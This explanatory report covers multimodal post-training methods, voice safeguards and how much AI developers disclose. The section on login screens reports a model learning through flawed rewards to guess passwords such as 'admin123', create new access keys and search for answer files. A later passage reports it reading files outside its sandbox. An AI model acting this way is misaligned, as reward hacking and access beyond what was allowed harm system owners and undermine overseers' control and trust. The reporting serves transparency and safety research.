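Alibaba splits Qwen3-Omni into two networks. The Thinker, with 30 billion parameters, takes text, images, sound and video as input and answers in text. The Talker, with 3 billion, converts the answer into speech. It also receives audio and visual features from the conversation, so it can match its tone to the situation. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, this split lets a developer put a safety filter between the two and change the text before the Talker speaks it.

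The Thinker's post-training starts with light supervised tuning on text, image, audio and mixed conversations. Distillation from larger text models follows, as with Qwen3-VL. The last stage is reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. Programs and judge models again provide the rewards, and the judge gets a reference answer where one exists. Qwen3 judges general tasks and Qwen2.5-VL judges visual ones. Neither model can process audio, so a correct remark about a speaker's tone is rewarded only if the reference answer supports it.

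The Talker has four stages of its own:

1. It learns to map the conversation to speech from hundreds of millions of examples.
2. It continues on cleaner data and longer conversations, which reduces the hallucinations it picked up from noisy recordings.
3. DPO trains it on preference pairs of speech samples in several languages. One sample might read "six tablets in 24 hours" clearly while the other skips a word.
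4. Fine-tuning on particular speakers gives it specific voices.

DPO here changes how the model sounds. It has no direct effect on what the Thinker decides to say.

Not every speech model has this separation. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies models that produce text and sound in one sequence. It defines a second gap for them as the accuracy of the text answer when the model only writes, minus its accuracy when the model also speaks. To reduce this gap, the paper proposes using the model's writing-only mode as the teacher. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler precaution of finishing reinforcement learning and freezing the reasoning network before training the speech output.

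### Do extra modalities cost performance?

Alibaba claims that Qwen3-Omni matches single-modality models of the same size "without any degradation". The company tested this in a careful experiment on base models, before post-training. It trained a text model, a vision model and an all-input model with the same text and image data and matched settings. The all-input model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 text tests, lower on five and the same on one. It beat the vision model on nine of 12 image and video tests. Most differences were small, and Alibaba did not repeat the experiment at other sizes because of the cost, but the result is good evidence that adding sound during pretraining need not damage other skills.

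The two released 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Omni, however, scored lower than the corresponding Qwen3 text models in 21 of 23 text comparisons. The thinking version scored 73.7 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 85.0 for its text counterpart. The direct-answer version scored 76.0 on logic puzzles, compared with 90.0. Different post-training, rather than the added modalities, could be the cause, but users of the released models get weaker text performance either way. Cao and colleagues also reported a 5.5% drop on typed questions.

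The successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, comes closer to matching its counterpart without audio. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) again reports no degradation. The larger version scores lower than its counterpart on 12 of 14 text tests, but its average across all 14 is only 1.4 points lower, and it scores higher on all six video tests.

Its Thinker first learns from specialist teachers for text, vision and audio. The Qwen Team acknowledges a "substantial gap" between the model's answers to spoken and written questions, particularly in dialogue. To reduce it, the team next has the model answer the written version of a question and uses that answer as the training target for the spoken version. X-OPD instead corrects the model's own answer to the spoken question. The Qwen Team doesn't publish a figure for how much its method closed the gap.

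A final stage of reinforcement learning targets long conversations, where the model had switched languages unexpectedly, changed persona or lost track of instructions. Voice agents that take actions also need to learn when to confirm a number they might have misheard before changing a customer's record. *SpeechGym* (2026) points out that earlier reinforcement learning for audio could not teach this because it treated each question separately.

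### Safeguards for voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is an early account of risks specific to voice. It separates what OpenAI trained into the model from what it left to other software. The percentages compare an early version of the model with the released one unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Risk | Post-training | Separate classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unauthorised voice | Example answers in preset voices | Detects other voices during the reply and blocks it | Caught all meaningful deviations in internal tests |
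| Identifying a speaker by voice | Refuse, but still identify famous quotes | None listed | Correct refusals 83% → 98%; correct answers 70% → 83% |
| Guessing sensitive traits | Refuse guesses about traits such as intelligence; hedge about accent | None listed | Correct behaviour 60% → 84% |
| Harmful spoken requests | Refusals learned from text | Checks transcripts of the request and the reply | Safe answers: 95% for text, 93% for audio |
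| Erotic or violent speech | None listed | Checks a transcript of the request | Not reported |

The first risk appeared during testing, when GPT-4o occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. Training on preset voices did not eliminate this, so OpenAI also uses a classifier that monitors the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. About 4–5% of its alarms were false, and OpenAI acknowledges that conversations in languages other than English may end unnecessarily.

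A classifier works less well for speaker identification, where the same request can be acceptable or not depending on the recording. GPT-4o should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites the Gettysburg Address, but refuse to name a celebrity who reads a random sentence. Post-training made the model good at refusing, but it still handled 17% of permitted requests wrongly. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), an outside evaluation, also found that the model tended to refuse one test of whether two recordings had the same speaker but answer another that was essentially identical.

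In the MMAligner tests, refusals carried over from text to speech far better than from text to images. One reason is that OpenAI made its spoken tests by converting existing written ones to synthetic speech, so the words still contained all the harm. The company also saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened the safeguards. A test with clean synthetic speech would miss these effects, and a classifier that reads transcripts would miss a threat conveyed only by tone.

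### Judging a video from its caption

For the LLaVA-Hound dataset, from 2024, GPT-4V wrote a detailed caption for each video. A language model then scored candidate answers against the caption, which avoided the work of checking them against the footage.

The caption limits the information available to the judge. Suppose a clip shows a woman taking two tablets, putting the box away, and coming back for a third. If the caption reads "a woman takes painkillers at a kitchen table", the judge has no basis for preferring "three" to "two". Captions can easily omit brief events and their order, and an error in the caption can lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

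In *LeanPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 of these pairs with ordinary DPO. Accuracy on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test, rose from 38.8% to 41.4%, but the score for detailed descriptions fell from 23.3 to 19.0.

They were mainly concerned with the problem behind mDPO's anchor, that DPO can make good answers less probable. The decline was steeper in their video model than in a text model, though the two models differ in more than their inputs. LeanPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

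$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid V, q, y_{<i})$$

Here $V$ is the video and $q$ the question. The model generates both answers. It writes the preferred one from the video, with the known correct answer as a hint, and then revises it. It writes the rejected one from a distorted copy of the video, without the hint. The preferred answer usually starts with the higher reward. The formula allows both rewards to fall together, but the preferred answer's reward was more stable during training than with DPO.

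LeanPO raised Video-MME accuracy to 43.6% and the description score to 26.5. DPO on the same new pairs reached 42.4% and 26.3, so almost all the improvement in descriptions came from better data. The gain depends on the model. LLaVA-Video, a stronger model, improved only from 59.4% to 59.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL improved from 58.9% to 61.7%.

The method doesn't solve the caption problem, because its hints come from the captions and answers in LLaVA-Hound. The main experiments also used only 16 frames per video, so a short action could fall between two frames. On one test of temporal understanding, LeanPO scored 2.72, below ordinary DPO's 2.95. None of the tests shuffled the frames, the check Xu used to detect a video model that had stopped using the video.

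### When sound and picture compete

Video with sound introduces another kind of error, in which the model infers from one track something that is missing from the other. It may report barking when a clip shows a dog with its mouth open but the soundtrack is silent, or describe a dog that never appears because the soundtrack contains barking.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, built 9,141 preference pairs from 1,076 videos to counter this. An audio model described each soundtrack in words. A vision model then answered a question with the video and this description, which gave the preferred answer, and again with the video alone, which gave the rejected one. The loss adds two terms to ordinary DPO:

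$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_V \mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{aud}}$$

Both new terms work like the image comparison in mDPO. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$ adds noise to the picture and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aud}}$ adds noise to the sound.

Before OmniDPO training, Qwen2.5-Omni answered yes to 81% of AVHBench questions about whether something was audible, although yes was the right answer to only half of them. OmniDPO lowered that share to 67% and raised accuracy from 67.6% to 77.5%. Accuracy on questions about visible things rose from 74.1% to 84.4%, but the model confirmed only 78.7% of the things that were there, down from 88.6%. DPO without OmniDPO's added terms barely helped with sounds and made answers to the visual questions worse. MiniCPM-o, which had less of a bias toward yes, gained only two to four points.

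The two noise terms apply whatever the question is. If a user asks what colour the box in the video is, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aud}}$ still penalises the model for being equally sure of "white" when the soundtrack is noisy. *MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) takes account of which input matters, training the model to keep its answer when the irrelevant input changes and to respond when the relevant one does. Its project page also describes a penalty for relying on the language prior, and reports better results than earlier preference methods with similar training budgets. The method depends on knowing which input a question needs, which is clear for the colour of a box but less so for "Is she upset?", where the face and the voice both matter.

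### Does feedback in one modality help the others?

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides 200,000 examples covering text, images, audio and video, with preference labels and written feedback on the answers. The project covers both understanding and generating these modalities. A shared dataset makes it possible to train one model on feedback on all four modalities, but training on everything at once can't show whether feedback about photos improves answers about recordings. Testing that requires training on feedback about one modality and evaluating the model on another.

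The best evidence that training transfers between modalities concerns reasoning. When Cao and colleagues distilled Qwen3-Omni on written questions alone, its average drop on spoken questions shrank from 11.3% to 6.9%. This was more than half of the full method's improvement. Training on spoken questions alone also helped with written ones. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), the best text-only recipe for Qwen2.5-Omni outperformed a complete audio-visual one and used less compute. The paper still recommends real audio and video for improving perception.

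For grounding, however, one experiment suggests that training on one modality can weaken performance on another. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with only the visual term of OmniDPO. On the audio part of a second benchmark, the share of absent sounds and events that the model correctly rejected fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. With only the audio term, correct rejections on the visual part fell from 86.5% to 82.5%. Using both terms together with ordinary DPO raised both figures above their starting points. These results cover only one model and one kind of training.

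## How much do developers disclose about these methods?

The companies with the most capable models publish long safety documents but very little about post-training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document on the model's training, safety tests and limits. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training in a little over 100 words. OpenAI writes that it used diverse datasets, filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and applied reinforcement learning so that the model reasons before it answers. The section doesn't mention images, human raters or preference pairs.

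Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Its section on training data and process has four sentences about the company's web crawler and one about the purpose of post-training. That purpose is to make the model an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave.

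Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the system card and earlier versions of that section. DeepLearning.AI's article on the earlier Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!*, lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

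### The same questions for each developer

The table compares the two companies' disclosures with those for Apertus 1.5, the open model from Swiss public institutions. The GPT-6 Astra entries in the first four rows are based on the card's section on data and training.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What multimodal feedback data? | Not stated | Partly: computer-use tasks, no amounts | Stated: text and images in RLVR, text only in preference training |
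| Who labelled it? | Not stated | Partly: paid workers, with no mention of images | Stated: programs and a judge model |
| What was the reward? | Not stated | Partly: examples of faulty rewards | Stated: checkable answers, then the judge's preferences |
| Which algorithm and stages? | Partly: reinforcement learning | Partly: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Stated: two supervised stages, RLVR, DPO, charter stage for the smaller model |
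| What safety data? | Partly: attacks from an automated attacker | Partly: alignment tasks, contents not described | Partly: a published charter, text only |
| Which safety tests by modality? | Partly: requests that combine text and images | Partly: separate tests of computer use | Not compared here |

Developers that partly disclose their methods vary widely in how much they reveal. Anthropic says that it hires workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't say how many workers there are or whether they compare descriptions of photos. OpenAI says that it improved its grading during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say what the graders reward.

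Google's latest safety document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is hard to use for this comparison. Its section on model training starts on page 8, and the next section starts on page 9. The headings for the following 80 pages sort the tests by risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. No heading separates text requests from requests with pictures or sound.

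Releasing a model's weights doesn't settle these questions either, since Google DeepMind left data sizes out of its report on the open-weight Gemma 4.

### Rewards for getting past a login screen

The most informative passage about multimodal post-training in these documents describes a mistake in Fable 5.1's reinforcement learning. Part of that training took place on simulated computers with a graphical interface, where a model typically works from screenshots. Anthropic found that a small fraction of the training mix contained tasks that opened on a login screen but didn't provide a password. The reward favoured attempts that got past the screen anyway, which gave the model an incentive to guess common passwords such as "admin123" and, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys.

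Anthropic then built test tasks in which it had not seen this problem during training. All its production models tried to guess the login details in every attempt, and in about 20% of attempts Fable 5.1 also used what Anthropic calls more egregious hacks. On a second set of unfamiliar tasks, which covered tricks such as searching for answer files, Fable 5.1's reward hacking rate was about 15%.

Anthropic audited the computer-use tasks and found that around half of the environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible. It removed these environments from future training runs, but Fable 5.1 had already been trained on them. The company had checked the tasks beforehand using older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the hacks.

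Anthropic's figures for coding look much better. In a large family of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the computer-use results, because they count only cheating that earned a reward, while the computer-use tests also count attempts. But Anthropic also says that hacking is harder to monitor in computer use, because the setting is so complex that its classifiers often can't determine whether an action counts as a hack.

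This account is more useful than a general statement about training methods, because other developers can check their own tasks for the same fault. But it leaves out the number of computer-use tasks, their share of the training and the algorithm. It also doesn't cover feedback on photos, charts or documents.

### What the image tests measure

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images, using a test set it introduced with ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product. The score is the share of responses that a grader classifies as safe. Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored slightly lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

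A score of this kind can't show how well refusals carry over from text to images, because that requires testing the same request in both forms, as in the MMAligner experiments. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, because the set contains only requests the model should not fulfil. A rise in safe responses can therefore hide needless refusals, as happened when Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank picture to requests for Qwen3-VL 2B. OpenAI measures needless refusals elsewhere in the card and reports an improvement, but it doesn't give separate results for requests with images.

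Anthropic reports how Fable 5.1 responds to both harmful and harmless requests, in tests that cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its own app, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. Comparing the two sets of results separates what the model learned in training from what written instructions add. Some of the failures were partial. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make the injection safer.

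Anthropic names the languages it covered in these tests but doesn't mention images, so readers can't tell whether any request included a photo. It also lists seven possible blind spots in its automated behavioural audit, a set of about 4,100 simulated investigations. One is that most of the investigations are in English. Anthropic doesn't list weak coverage of images, although the audit does include some work on a graphical desktop.

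Reporting on hallucination is similarly unclear. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 "hallucinates inputs" less than earlier models, and defines the phrase as inventing or misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. An image could count as a file, but the card gives no separate figure for claims about images, such as a CHAIR or POPE score.

Most of the vision numbers measure ability rather than safety. In the table, "tools" means the model could crop the image and run code on it.

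| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 100 tasks on specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code for a 3D part shown from several angles | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 professional tasks with long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the two shapes overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. In a fourth test, OSWorld 2.0, the model operates a computer from screenshots. It fully completed 41.7% of the 108 tasks.

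On Chartography, Fable 5.1 gets fewer than half of the charts right without tools and most of them right with tools. A developer who plans to use the model without cropping and code can't rely on the higher score. GDP.pdf includes dosage tables, so it resembles the medicine box example, but Anthropic doesn't publish a score with the documents removed. Asadi and colleagues' tests without images suggest that such a baseline would be useful.

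Neither OpenAI's section on vision nor Anthropic's section on multimodal ability includes a test with sound or video.

### How disclosure has changed since GPT-4V

OpenAI's first system card for a model with image input, GPT-4V, appeared in September 2023. It was much shorter, but most of it was about images. OpenAI said that it first trained the model on text and images to predict the next word, then fine-tuned it with RLHF. It also said that it added multimodal data in post-training so that the model would more reliably refuse to give illicit advice or guess things about people from their photos. The card discussed risks specific to pictures, including identifying people, working out where a photo was taken and misreading medical scans.

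The GPT-4o card of 2024 did something similar for voice. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section on vision has shrunk to two short paragraphs and a table. OpenAI now gives far more space to other subjects, such as cyberattacks, attempts to bypass refusals, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. So disclosure has shifted to the risks that OpenAI considers most serious rather than simply declining, and OpenAI now treats images as routine.

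Readers can't use the cards to measure progress over these three years. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic's figures for older models also shift from card to card as it updates its tests.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, rates how much companies disclose about their models. The 2025 edition gives each company a score out of 100 (Wan et al., 2025). It covers 15 major areas, including data acquisition, model access and monitoring after release (Stanford University, 2025). A company can score highly by publishing this information even if its practices are poor.

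The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average for the remaining 12 companies is about 35.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. Wan and colleagues added new indicators and rated several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also published less, or published late. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Readers would normally look in a technical report for a description of post-training, so a missing or late report matters here, even though the Index covers much more than post-training.

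Stanford University names training data as one of four topics on which the whole industry is opaque, along with training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for "upstream" matters, which include data and other resources for building a model. One possible reason is that business customers ask for this information before they buy, but the comparison can't establish that with only four companies in the group and IBM's score so high.

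### What the law makes public

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an account of post-training. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on their training methods, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise. For models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, the documentation must also cover adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. Complete documentation would fill in most of the table above. But developers must give it to the EU's AI Office only on request, and they have to publish only a summary of the training content.

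California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, and whether they used synthetic data. Fine-tuning counts as training under the law, so preference pairs about photos should be covered. But developers can comply without describing the reward or the algorithm.

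California's other law, SB 53, is about catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and a report on each new frontier model, but they may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. The report must list the types of output the model supports. Anthropic's statement that Claude "outputs text only" provides this information, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose how they trained a model to interpret images. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

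Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 model providers, argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, and that private disclosure alone can't create trust and accountability. The report concerns the effects of models after release, but its argument applies equally well to training methods. An official who reads the EU documentation may be able to find a badly designed reward, but researchers who want to know whether the same reward causes hallucinations in other models won't have access to that documentation.

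### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Before publishing the chapter on alignment, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft with internal discussions. In the instructions, Anthropic explained why it withholds some information. It preferred to be as transparent as possible without revealing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it could not support. Claude Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps known inside the company. A review by the developer's own model is weak assurance, though readers did learn from this one that the list was incomplete.

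The argument that disclosure enables misuse is strongest for the content of safety data. A collection of harmful requests with photos, marked to show which ones the model still answers, would be a useful guide for an attacker. The argument is much weaker for the facts in the table, because an attacker gains little from knowing that a company used 50,000 preference pairs with images, or that human raters could see the picture.

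Competition better explains why developers withhold those facts. They spend heavily on choosing data and rewards, and a rival could copy the result cheaply. Yet Alibaba competes with both companies and has published most of Qwen3-VL's post-training recipe, so competition evidently doesn't prevent a developer from disclosing much more than one sentence.

One reason to publish methods is that other researchers can replicate them. Chakraborty and colleagues published their text-only unlearning method, so Hu and colleagues could repeat it and find that it damaged the model's general abilities. If a company had announced the same result without the method, nobody outside the company could have discovered the problem.

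Outside evaluators also find problems that developers miss. While evaluating Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners noticed that the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A search of older results showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as mild but acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught this and other recent cases. To find the problem, the partner needed access to the model, not a description of its training, and a company can provide one without the other.

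### What outsiders cannot find out

Anyone with access to a commercial model can study its behaviour. Researchers can blank out the photo of the medicine box, change the six on the label to an eight, or make the same harmful request in text and in a picture. Several groups described in earlier sections ran tests like these on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Outside researchers can't trace what they find to a step in training. The experiments that did so, such as Ye and colleagues' training on gray rectangles and Xu's repeated tests of a video model during training, all required control over the training. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 unless the developer provides the data, the reward and the intermediate versions of the model.

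Suppose one of these models reads "six" on the label but still answers "eight". Post-training may have rewarded answers that matched the usual limit, or the raters may have compared answers without looking closely at the photo. The habit may instead come from pretraining. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and readers can't tell from the published documents which one is responsible.

Improvements are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI explains that half of the prompts in its tests of attempts to bypass refusals came from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. This lets readers judge whether the model learned a general skill or only how to handle the attacks it was trained on, and it reveals nothing that would help a competitor. The section on vision contains no such information, so Astra's higher scores on harmful requests with images could mean that it recognises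 danger in pictures better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that its training included requests much like those in the test.
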